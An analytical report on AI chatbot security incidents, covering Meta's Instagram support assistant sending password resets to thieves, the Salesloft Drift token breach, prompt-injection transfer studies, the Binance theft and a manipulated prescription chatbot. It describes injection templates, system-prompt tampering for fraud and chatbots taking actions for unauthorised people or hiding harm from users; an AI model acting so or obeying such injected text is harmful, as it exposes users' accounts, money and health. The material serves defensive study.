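Two press reports misstate the figure of 20,225. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security) says Meta notified "at least" 20,225 people that hackers had compromised their accounts, but that number is a maximum. SecurityWeek correctly notes that the true total could be smaller. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) says all of them are in the United States, but Maine asks on its form only for the total number of people affected, without specifying a country.

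The state figures give some reason to doubt that all 20,225 affected users were American. Meta reported 30 in Maine and 37 in Nebraska, which have about 0.4% and 0.6% of the US population. If all the users were American and spread evenly by population, there would have been roughly 80 in Maine and 120 in Nebraska. This is weak evidence, because the thieves wanted particular usernames and had no reason to choose victims evenly across states.

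The maximum also counts only accounts that someone probably entered. It excludes accounts where a hacker reset the password but two-factor authentication then blocked the login. Meta has not said how many of those there were.

Meta told Nebraska it was "unaware of what, if any, personal information was accessed". An intruder could have read the account owner's private messages, seen their date of birth and contact details, and found the other services linked to the account.

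### What two-factor authentication stopped

The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* says the hackers bypassed two-factor authentication "entirely", and Android Authority also reports a bypass. CPO Magazine attributes the claim to some of the victims.

Meta says the opposite. According to its letter, a hacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Meta has an interest in saying so, but the hackers who released the video also told their followers that the method failed on every account with multi-factor authentication, the broader term for the same protection. They had good reason to exaggerate the method's power, so their admission is fairly convincing.

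Much of the confusion probably comes from the emailed code, which was a step in resetting the password. The second factor is a separate check at login, which an account has only if its owner has turned it on. Tangermann, however, writes that changing the address allowed the hackers to complete two-factor authentication. The same distinction may explain why IBTimes UK's *Instagram Hackers Bypass Two-Factor Authentication Using AI Video Generators* opens by saying the attackers took accounts without "triggering" a two-factor challenge, since an account without that protection had no challenge to trigger.

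Two-factor authentication stopped the login but apparently not the password reset before it, so an owner who had it switched on could still find her password changed. Attackers may also have got past two-factor authentication in the cases where victims reported a bypass. Meta's count cannot rule this out because, by definition, it excludes everyone with two-factor authentication.

### A bug or a bad design?

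Meta has annoyed many of its critics by writing in its letter that the "tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended". It blames "a bug in a separate code path" for the failure to check the email address. By "tool", Meta means the whole support assistant, rather than a single function that the model can call.

On this reading, the assistant did its job by passing a request to the account recovery software, which should have rejected it. This is plausible, and it fits Meta's response. Meta promised to fix the check where requests enter Instagram's recovery system and did not mention retraining the model.

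Still, Meta's letter is not entirely consistent. Meta first says the vulnerability was in the AI-assisted recovery system, then describes that same system as working properly. It also says that disabling the assistant removed the faulty code path from service, which suggests the code was part of the service the assistant provided, even if a different team wrote it.

Meta was the model provider, the platform vendor and the deployer, so it controlled both the assistant and the separate code path, along with the logs from each. The distinction between the two would matter more if different companies were responsible for them, such as a bank and its chatbot vendor, because each could then reasonably blame the other.

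Critics say Meta's mistake came earlier, when it decided to give a chatbot this power at all. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", objects in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* (2026) that Meta let its assistant "fast-forward through the entire account recovery process". He advises companies not to connect a support bot to anything that allows a takeover in a single step. In Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift similarly said Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

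These two explanations are compatible. There was a programming error, and because of a design error, nothing else caught it. Willison and Westnedge are asking for controls around the model, and a working check on the email address would have been one.

Schneier expects Meta to have blocked this particular trick, but argues that there are many others, that nobody can block them as a class, and that chatbots are "not trustworthy enough for this application". Whether he is right depends on what the repaired system allows. If ordinary software will send a reset link only to an address already on the account, a thief can't get the link by persuading the model, though the owner might receive an email she didn't ask for.

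But this rule shuts out users who have lost their old email account, just as a bank customer who has lost her phone can't use a code sent to her old number. Meta has other ways of recognising people, including familiar devices and an optional selfie video, and software can require one of them before accepting a new address. If the company instead lets the model decide whose story is believable, Schneier's objection applies again in full.

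Human support agents do not always stop account thieves. The Next Web argues that a human agent would have checked the caller's identity first, but the same article recalls that thieves used to bribe telecoms staff to obtain valuable usernames. The threat researcher Ian Goldin also told Krebs on Security that support employees fall for deception. A missing software check is different because anyone who finds it can exploit it. Meta had advertised that its assistant was available around the clock and typically responded in under five seconds, which helped thieves as well as customers.

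### Was it prompt injection?

Reuters reported that experts regarded the attack as prompt injection. IBTimes UK reported that independent researchers called it a "textbook" case, but Willison thinks it hardly qualifies as prompt injection.

He has the better argument, at least if Meta's explanation of the cause is correct. In their video, the hackers simply asked for a service the assistant was built to provide. They hid no instructions in the request and didn't try to make the model abandon its rules. An honest user who gave an address that wasn't on her account would have triggered the same fault.

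Meta has not published the instructions it gave the assistant or the conversations that led to the thefts, and either could change this assessment. If the system prompt included an instruction to confirm ownership before requesting a reset, and the hackers' messages led the model to skip that step, the label would fit better. Even then, the recovery software would have been flawed because it relied on the model to confirm ownership.

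"Confused deputy" describes the incident more accurately than "prompt injection", since the assistant started password resets for people who had no right to them. The choice of label affects the remedy. A filter for injected commands probably would not have flagged a polite request for a reset link, and training the model to resist such commands would not have added the missing check that two email addresses matched.

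### What an ordinary test would have found

This kind of check has long been a standard security requirement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls it access enforcement and lists it as control AC-3 in its catalogue of security measures. The control requires a system to apply its rules about who may do what to every request. The consultancy Tech Jack Solutions (2026) connects the Meta incident to this control.

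Testing for the fault would have required no expertise in AI. A tester could have set up a trial account, asked for a reset link to be sent to an address that did not belong to it, and checked whether the system refused. The tester could also have bypassed the model by sending the request directly to the recovery software. The result would not have depended on clever wording, as it does in tests of a model's resistance to manipulation. The system would have failed the test if it sent even one link to the wrong address.

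The test would have worked only if it covered the route that the assistant used. Meta's phrase "a separate code path" suggests that the company had more than one way to start a recovery, and the others may have checked the address correctly. Passing the test on the normal "forgot password" page would not have shown whether the assistant made the same check. Tech Jack Solutions therefore advises organisations to confirm that every support tool applies the same identity checks as their standard recovery process.

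Meta has not disclosed when the bug entered its software. It may have been there at launch, or a later update may have introduced it after testing ended. Repeating the test whenever the software changes can help a company catch bugs introduced by updates. The company can also have a program compare the destination of each reset link with the address on the account and raise an alarm when they differ. Either measure could have shortened the 44 days, though the alarm would sometimes go off for genuine owners with new addresses.

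### Repairs, relaunch and the law

After shutting down the assistant, Meta required a security check for access to the affected accounts and told their owners to reset their passwords through verified channels. It promised to fix the email check before relaunching the assistant, and began reviewing similar recovery processes across its platforms. According to Maine's filing, Meta formally notified users on June 19 and did not offer them identity theft protection.

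For some victims, the assistant was also the only available help. Users told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human. In a post quoted by CPO Magazine, one user complained of spending six hours trying to get human support while the AI supplied four broken links. Others recovered their accounts quickly. Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, told Reuters that she reinstated hers in about five to ten minutes.

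It is unclear whether the Instagram recovery service has returned. No public announcement of a relaunch had appeared by early December 2026. In late September, Meta's product page for the support assistant still listed password resets, "now on Facebook and coming soon to Instagram", and help for some locked-out users in the United States and Canada. But the wording closely follows the March announcement, so Meta may not have updated the page. The page does not mention High Touch Support by name.

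Meta still uses automated support. In August it made an AI assistant the main support channel for outside developers who build on its platforms, as Hutchinson reported in *Meta makes AI Developer Assistant its primary support option* (2026).

No regulator had publicly announced an investigation or a fine over the incident by early December. Meta had notified the attorneys general of California, Maine, Nebraska and Vermont, but the law requires such notices after a breach, and they do not mean that a state has opened a case. In June, ClassActionU, a website about class actions, was inviting victims to join one against Meta, but no lawsuit over the incident had come to light by December.

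The closest court case is older and concerns Facebook. Law360's *Isgur v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024) covers a proposed class action by users who accuse Meta of letting hackers take over their accounts. A federal judge in California dismissed it in January 2026, finding that the users had not described a viable breach of contract, but allowed them to amend their complaint. In June, Meta was asking the court to dismiss their third amended complaint, according to MLex's *Meta files reply for dismissing amended US claims over hackers' actions* (2026).

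Six months without a penalty is weak evidence of how regulators will eventually treat the incident. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) fined Meta €251 million over a breach affecting about 29 million Facebook accounts more than six years after the company reported it.

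## When does one compromised chatbot become a problem for hundreds of organisations?

Meta's faulty password resets harmed the users of one company. In August 2025, thieves who had broken into Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, used what they found there to take records from hundreds of organisations. Salesloft's chatbot, Drift, is an AI assistant that talks to visitors on a company's website and connects possible buyers with its sales staff.

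The thieves stole credentials from the computers behind Drift's service and did not manipulate its language model. The headline of CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* links the thefts to a "third-party AI agent". That describes the product correctly, but a reader could easily conclude that someone had used prompts to extract data from the AI.

### From the vendor's code to its customers' records

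Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company posts security notices, outlines the findings of the investigation firm Mandiant. Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where companies store their software's source code. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the systems behind Drift and Salesloft's main product. The intruder then got into Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's rented computing service, and took the access tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.

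Parts of this route are still unclear. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account. Mandiant reported in its final summary that the intruder searched for secrets and copied some from environment variables, settings a program reads when it runs. Programmers often keep passwords for other services there, so the intruder may have used a stolen password to get into the AWS environment, but Salesloft has not confirmed this.

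Salesloft also said that a weakness in Drift was not the cause, according to SecurityWeek. That may be true of the chatbot's own software, but it is less convincing as a defence of the whole service, which stored valid tokens for hundreds of companies where the intruder could reach them. The clean-up also included replacing secrets that investigators found in the code.

Google's threat intelligence group described the next stage on August 26 in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). From August 8 until at least August 18, the thieves used the tokens to enter customers' accounts at Salesforce, whose software many companies use for their sales and support records. They did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce itself, because each customer had authorised Drift to connect and the thieves were using Drift's credentials.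 They exported large volumes of records and searched them for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google concluded that the thieves mainly wanted credentials.

Google analyst Austin Larsen told CyberScoop that the company knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes the same comments, in which he also said the thieves had used a program to automate the theft at each organisation. Once they had the tokens, stealing from another victim took little extra work.

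Not all of the 700 organisations are confirmed to have had data stolen, and some may have lost nothing. The identity company Okta, for example, found that someone had tried to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account and failed, as The Record reported. By early September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). That number is probably too low, since a company that lost only business contact details might not have announced it.

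### Why support tickets contained passwords

*The impact of the Salesloft Drift breach on Cloudflare and our customers* (Cloudflare, 2025) is the most detailed account from a victim. Cloudflare runs security and content delivery services for other companies' websites. It used Drift to let visitors to its own site contact the company, and Salesforce to manage customer support.

The thieves first entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12. Over the next two days they worked out how the company organised its records and how many requests the system would accept. On August 16 they returned to count the support cases. The next day they copied the text of those cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

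Cloudflare does not ask customers to put passwords or keys in support tickets, but a customer whose service has stopped working may paste in a log or configuration file that contains a working key. The key stays in the ticket after the problem is solved. Many keys follow a recognisable pattern, so a program can find them in a huge collection of tickets.

Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which let customers' programs use its services. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity connected with them. But the search was for Cloudflare's own credentials, and Cloudflare could not have replaced any password a customer had pasted in for another company's service.

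A chatbot that puts visitors in touch with a company has no obvious need to read years of support tickets. If the chatbot's token had only allowed it to add new enquiries, the thieves would have got very little from Cloudflare. Cloudflare now advises others to enforce least privilege on every connected application.

Losses varied with what each customer had connected to Drift. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the thieves had mostly taken business contact details, sales records and basic case data, but it warned a limited number of customers that they might have lost more sensitive data. Elastic, a software company, found that its Salesforce account was untouched, but it had also connected Drift to email, which exposed one mailbox.

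### Revoking the tokens and shutting down Drift

On August 20, two days after the last theft that Google had dated, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce. In its first notice, Salesloft said the problem did not affect customers who had not connected the two products.

Larsen and colleagues contradicted that reassurance eight days later, on August 28, when they reported that the thieves had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They now advised every Drift customer to treat any token connected to the product as potentially compromised.

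Cloudflare learned on August 23 that it was a victim and notified its affected customers on September 2. Customers who had pasted keys into Cloudflare tickets therefore heard about the danger 16 days after the theft, and some may never have used Drift or known of Salesloft.

The response affected companies that the thieves had not touched. Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main product as a precaution and restored the connection on September 7. Investigators found only limited signs of reconnaissance in that product. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5, which removed the chatbot from its customers' websites. The basic chat function returned 11 days later, and connections to other software followed gradually.

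In March 2026, Salesloft, by then called Clari + Salesloft, announced that it was phasing out Drift, according to destinationCRM's *Clari + Salesloft Partners with 1mind* (2026). The company presents this as a move to more advanced technology and does not mention the breach in its announcement. It is referring Drift's customers to 1mind, another vendor of AI sales assistants, so those who accept the referral will again share a vendor.

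### Seven a year or 700 at once

A calculation shows why sharing a vendor matters even if it does not increase any one deployer's risk. Suppose 700 deployers each run a separate chatbot, each with an independent 1% chance of a breach per year. On average, seven will have a breach each year, and the number will be between two and twelve in about 97% of years.

Now suppose all 700 deployers use one vendor, which has a 1% yearly chance of a breach that exposes all of them. The average is still seven a year (1% of 700), but in 99 years out of 100 no deployers are exposed, and in the remaining year all 700 are. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which seven vendors each serve 100 deployers.

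| | 700 separate chatbots | Seven vendors | One vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk for each deployer | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of deployers breached per year | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Chance of a year with no breaches | 0.09% | 93% | 99% |
| Chance of 20 or more deployers breached in a year | below 0.005% | 7% | 1% |
| Chance of all 700 breached in a year | practically zero | practically zero | 1% |

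Each deployer has the same 1% risk in all three cases, so one that looks only at its own risk has no reason to ask who else uses the vendor. The difference matters to those who have to respond to all the breaches. A firm that could investigate seven breaches spread over a year could not investigate 700 in a week. Financial regulators worry for similar reasons when firms depend heavily on a few suppliers.

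The calculation leaves out some advantages of a shared vendor, such as that a specialist may protect its systems much better than a small deployer could. If the vendor's yearly risk were 0.2%, the average would fall from seven breaches a year to 1.4, though the worst case would still be 700. Each deployer would be sensible to join that vendor, but together their choices would create a systemic risk that none of them had separately.

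A breach at the vendor also does not always compromise every customer. The attempt on Okta's Salesforce account failed, and at Elastic the attackers reached one mailbox but not the customer records. However, a deployer that hires a vendor is exposed to the vendor's mistakes as well as its own, because its staff can still lose a password.

### How a compromise spreads beyond the vendor

A compromise can reach many organisations through a shared platform vendor, a shared model, tokens that give access to other systems, or stolen customer data that criminals later use for fraud. The Drift breach involved a shared vendor and tokens of this kind, and Cloudflare expected fraud to follow.

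An attacker who breaks into a shared vendor can harm many of its customers at once. Some attacks need no break-in. In the plugin study by Kaya and colleagues, one kind of programming mistake left thousands of websites open to forged conversations. An outage at a shared vendor also affects many customers at once, as Drift's did in September.

Tokens spread the damage because anyone who holds them can use them. In this case the attackers moved from Salesloft's code to Drift's AWS environment, then to customers' Salesforce accounts, and then reached keys that those customers' own customers had pasted into tickets. Each step could lead to another company. Mitchell (2025) writes in *The SalesLoft Drift Chatbot Is Set to Go Offline* that the tokens in many reported cases also connected to services such as OpenAI and Microsoft Azure.

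The thieves may already have been trying this. Cloudflare's logs show that on August 9, three days before they entered its Salesforce account, they tested a token that appeared to belong to a Cloudflare customer. The token did not work. Cloudflare does not know where the thieves got it, but suggests it may have come from another Drift customer.

Companies can make stolen tokens less useful by limiting where they can be used. Mitchell is sceptical, because tying a token to one place is difficult when several vendors are involved and modern services' internet addresses keep changing. Drift was an easier case because Salesloft had a list of the addresses that all genuine Drift traffic came from. After the breach, it told customers to treat any other address as suspect. A customer that had blocked all other addresses before the breach would probably have kept these thieves out.

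Stolen customer data can cause harm long after a company has replaced every token. The Cloudflare cases included names, email addresses, phone numbers and descriptions of what had gone wrong. A caller who mentions a real problem from last month is much more believable than one who knows only a name. Cloudflare suspected that the thieves would use the data in targeted attacks on customers of the affected companies, though it had not observed any.

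Thieves can also use such data to deceive chatbots. Suppose a thief learns from a bank's support tickets that a customer lost her phone last week. He can pose as her, mention the lost phone, and ask the bank's chatbot to change her phone number. The bank can replace a stolen key in minutes, but the thief will still know the customer's history.

### Does an attack on one model work on others?

An attack could spread through a shared model without anyone breaking into a vendor. An attacker who finds a message that manipulates one bank's chatbot can try it on every other chatbot that uses the same model. His success depends on how well the message works with those chatbots' instructions and tools. A deployer could protect itself by choosing a different model, but only if the message doesn't work on that model too.

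The largest early source of evidence is a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules, and more than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded. The agents used 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as managing patient records or selling medicines.

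The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt per task, the attacks made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the rate approached 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

Attacks that beat the more resistant models were the most likely to work on other models. Models from the same company also tended to share weaknesses, and the researchers warned of "correlated failures" across AI systems. One attack template needed only a new request in the middle to work in other tasks. It succeeded in 58% of the tasks on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B, which is from a different company.

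Those rates overstate what a random attack would achieve, because the researchers chose attacks already known to work. The template is more worrying for deployers that share a model, because it suggests that an attacker may not need to learn much about each organisation's chatbot before attacking it.

Gray Swan's next competition, in late 2025, focused on indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, hid this from its user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

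To measure transfer, the researchers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks again on all 13 models and two others. The results were lopsided:

- The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models.
- Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On other weak models they worked 25% to 64% of the time.

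So an attacker who could beat the strongest model had a good chance against the rest, but success against a weak model was a poor predictor of success against a strong one. The first of these results rests on only 44 attacks, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Competitors could also adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may have made transfer look easier than it is.

The same competition produced another reusable template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with special controls. One participant's 63 nearly identical versions of it worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. Dziemian and colleagues gave competitors more help than most real attackers would have, including a view of the whole conversation and the exact action they had to trigger. An attacker who planted the same text for hundreds of unfamiliar chatbots would probably do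 worse.

Attacks transferred much less between models in a test of payment agents. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed 2,809 attacks against 14 models across three levels of the test. Only 83 caused an unpermitted payment on any model. Of those, 43 worked on exactly one model, and the most successful worked on five. Attacks that only got a model to request a payment transferred far more readily.

These findings can be reconciled because Gray Swan's high rates come from attacks that skilled people had already used to beat a very resistant model, while most of the attacks in the payment test beat no model. A deployer that switched models after an attack would probably escape that attack, as *APort Vault* concludes, but would gain no general protection. Similarly, a mix of models across an industry would stop many weak attacks from spreading but do less against the best ones.

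Old attacks are less useful against the newest models. Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the competition now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

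But these researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, also showed that a new attack could still succeed. They had 16 AI agents work together to find an injection that would make a model call an irrelevant tool, with up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The agents succeeded in 34 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model tested, and in 99 against each of three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

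The actions in that test were mostly harmless, so they gave a model fewer signs of an attack than a request for someone's money would have. The test was also run with the protections that Google puts around its models switched off. The agents tailored each attack to one scenario, so the test does not show that any of them would work on hundreds of chatbots. It does show that resistance to last year's attacks is poor evidence that a model will resist new ones.

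### Is this just ordinary supply-chain risk?

Much of the Drift breach would have been the same if Drift had been a calendar or a mailing-list program. The breach is an example of what security engineers call supply-chain risk, the danger that an attacker reaches an organisation through a supplier. A company could have understood the breach and prepared for it without knowing about prompt injection.

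Later cases support this view. In June 2026, attackers broke into the systems that Klue, a market-intelligence company, used to connect to its customers' software. They reached data in Salesforce and other sales platforms, according to *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026). At least five cybersecurity companies confirmed that they were affected (Poireault, 2026, *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*). Klue's chief executive said "a single compromise can ripple across many organizations" (Nichols, 2026, *Klue hack leads to customer data breach*).

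Acquia, which provides website hosting and software, had a similar breach in December 2026. Attackers stole configuration data from its customers' environments, and the company told customers to replace any credentials stored there (Arghire, 2026, *Acquia Data Breach Puts Customer Credentials at Risk*). Neither breach depended on a customer-facing chatbot.

The objection is therefore right about Drift, and largely right about shared vendors, tokens and stolen data. Calling the breach an "AI attack" could do harm if it led deployers to spend money on a more resistant model and leave a token with excessive permissions in place. Chatbots may enlarge this ordinary problem, because each new task a vendor offers tends to require another connection to the customer's systems. That is a difference of degree, and other business software has the same tendency.

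The shared model adds a more distinctive risk, because an attacker can reach it through a public chat window or a customer review, without stolen credentials. The evidence that one attack could spread this way comes from competitions and laboratory tests, so it is weaker than the evidence from Drift, where thefts actually happened. Still, better AI may make such attacks easier to find. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, three older Gemini models failed to beat Gemini 4 Argon in any of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. When Gemini 4 Argon was itself the attacker, it succeeded in 13 scenarios.

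AI could also make a vendor breach worse. An intruder at a chatbot vendor could steal data or alter code, as at any software company, but might also change the system prompts that the vendor stores for its customers. In *APort Vault*, at the level where the prompt told the models to comply, 386 of 853 multi-message attacks beat at least one model, and 13 of those attacks beat 13 of the 14 models. An intruder who controlled the prompts would hardly need a clever attack. Salesloft's published findings about Drift do not mention any change to what the chatbot told visitors.

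The remedies differ too. Salesloft and Salesforce could cut off the stolen Salesforce tokens in a day, and customers could reconnect with new ones. A model provider that learned of an attack on its model could block the known wording just as quickly, but attackers could reword the attack. Withdrawing the model would stop the attack, but it would also shut down every chatbot that had no other model to switch to.

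## What could a compromised chatbot do in finance, health care, energy and public services?

An attacker who takes control of a chatbot can use only the records and tools that the deployer has connected to it. These may include account details at a bank or a list of prescriptions at a clinic, while a city council's chatbot may have access only to the council's own web pages. The same trick could therefore cost a bank customer her savings but only embarrass the council.

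### Banking: account changes and false warnings

Most financial chatbots seem to explain things and look things up rather than move money. In the British survey described earlier, few firms used AI agents for sensitive work such as initiating payments. A typical banking chatbot answers questions about fees and, for logged-in customers, may also show recent transactions, block a lost card or update contact details.

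An attacker who got the chatbot to show him another customer's transactions would learn who pays her and where she shops, which would help him impersonate her. Getting the chatbot to block her card would be a nuisance, but getting it to change her phone number could let him take over the account.

The closest real incident is the one at Meta. The evidence about banks comes mainly from tests such as Zhang's benchmark, in which the models agreed to forbidden requests but had no tools to carry them out.

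A chatbot without tools could still help thieves. An intruder who broke into a chatbot platform vendor could rewrite the system prompts it stores for banks, so that the chatbots tell customers their accounts are under attack and they should move their money to a "safe account" that belongs to the intruder. Fraudsters already tell this story by phone, and banks warn customers not to believe unexpected callers. That warning would not cover a conversation that the customer started herself on the bank's real website.

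This hypothetical scenario shows why limits on the chatbot's tools are not enough. The bank's payment system would receive a payment that a logged-in customer intended to make. The bank's best chance of stopping the fraud would be to delay first payments to new recipients or notice that many customers had begun paying the same few accounts.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, using one of the company's own AI tools in part of the attack. Binance published an initial report five days later, and The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) describes the main steps.

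In June, a Binance engineer downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. His team develops the company's wallets, the systems that store and transfer its cryptocurrency. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the hackers had already learned what he and his colleagues did. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After interviews that included a video call with the supposed chief executive of an invented company, he downloaded a coding test that contained malicious software.

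On October 20, the hackers used this second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. They found a token on one of them that let its holder deploy software on Binance's servers, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Nine days later, they ran a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets. The first transfers took four minutes, and the last came nearly four hours after the attack began.

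US authorities blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, for the Binance theft (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies this, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

Customers almost certainly did not use the AI tool. Binance describes it as internal, the hackers reached it through an engineer's computer, and no press account mentions customers using it. The theft is therefore evidence about staff tools, but it does not show that someone could rob an exchange through its customer chatbot.

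Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, thinks the AI tool was the only new element in the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the others: tampered software, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he says. Segal's company sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but emphasizing the AI tool does not obviously help him sell that software.

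He is probably right that the rest was familiar, since security experts have warned about North Korean job interviews for years. But it is hard to judge how important the tool was, because the press accounts leave out what it did. It may have had access to machines that the second engineer could not reach himself, in which case it was a confused deputy. Or the hackers may have used it only to find information about colleagues faster than they could by hand. Binance rebuilt its internal AI tools afterwards, which fits either explanation.

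Segal also calls this the first large incident to raise the question of what hackers can do with a victim's own AI tools. Researchers had raised it earlier, for instance when Zenity attacked Salesforce's assistant for employees through a public web form. A bank could check whether its staff assistant and customer chatbot use the same token. If they do, a customer who manipulates the chatbot could get some of an employee's powers.

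### What financial supervisors require

Financial supervisors mostly treat a chatbot that a bank gets from a supplier like any other third-party technology. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and investment firms since January 2025. It requires them to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, test their systems, report major incidents and have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports an important function.

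DORA's stricter contract rules apply to a chatbot only if it supports a function that DORA classes as "critical or important". A chatbot that helps customers get back into their accounts might meet that test, while one that gives out opening hours probably doesn't. A bank could add account recovery to an existing chatbot without thinking of it as a new service.

A bank must send its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. But it can't report a breach its supplier hasn't told it about. In the Drift breach, Cloudflare learned it was a victim six days after thieves had copied its support cases.

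DORA also gives EU supervisors direct oversight of the suppliers that matter most to the financial system. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Many banks rent models through those clouds, so supervisors can more easily examine how a model reaches the bank than how its provider trained it.

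In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20 countries, warned that dependence on a few AI suppliers could cause instability. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the same concern in April 2025, especially about services that firms could not quickly move to another supplier. Neither body set a limit on how many banks may share a model.

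Setting such a limit would be difficult with the available information. The Financial Stability Board reported in October 2025 that supervisors were still at an early stage in monitoring AI use. Banks often contract with a platform vendor, which chooses the model provider and may change it. Twenty banks, each using a different vendor, could therefore depend on the same model without knowing that the others do.

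### Health care: the prescription chatbot in Utah

Most patient-facing chatbots book appointments, answer questions about symptoms or remind people to take their medicine. But in January 2026, Utah began a pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* describes the pilot as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system take part legally in decisions about renewing prescriptions.

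The law firm Hooper Lundy (2026) explains that patients with chronic conditions such as diabetes can use the service to refill a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply of a medicine that a licensed provider has already prescribed. About 190 medicines qualified, according to the consumer group Public Citizen (2026). Utah waived certain rules for a year to allow the trial (Fortune, 2026).

The security company Mindgard tested Doctronic's chatbot in the same month. After its researchers gave the chatbot a fake regulatory bulletin, it said it would triple the standard dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, according to The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026). The researchers also got it to repeat vaccine conspiracy theories and recommend methamphetamine as a treatment. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) calls the techniques relatively simple. The researchers alerted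 Doctronic in January and said in March that the flaws were still there.

Doctronic responded that Mindgard had tested its public chatbot, not the one in the pilot, and Utah's AI office supported this response. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle also told MedCity News (2026) that persuading a chatbot to write unsafe text in one session "doesn't authorize a prescription" and doesn't affect other users. He added that the pilot does not allow new prescriptions, changes to treatment or renewals of controlled substances such as OxyContin.

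Pavelle's second answer deals well with the OxyContin result. If ordinary software checks each request against a list of permitted medicines and the patient's existing prescriptions, an OxyContin order will not reach the pharmacy, whatever dose appears in the model's reply. The first answer is harder to assess because Axios described the chatbot as the system behind the refill service, and it is unclear how much the two have in common.

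Neither answer deals with lies that stay within the rules. Renewing a permitted drug at the usual dose can still be dangerous if the patient has since become pregnant or started another drug. Human doctors may also miss a patient's lies, but a physician named Smith told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that when he sees people after six months, their history or situation has often changed. A useful test would give the pilot's own system a fictional patient whose condition had changed and check whether it still approved the refill.

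Someone who had stolen a patient's personal details might also try to order her medicine. The weak point would be identity verification, as it was at Meta, so the quality of the model's medical knowledge would make no difference.

Utah's main safeguard was human review. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board urged Utah to suspend the pilot. The state declined, noting in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed physician reviews every refill.

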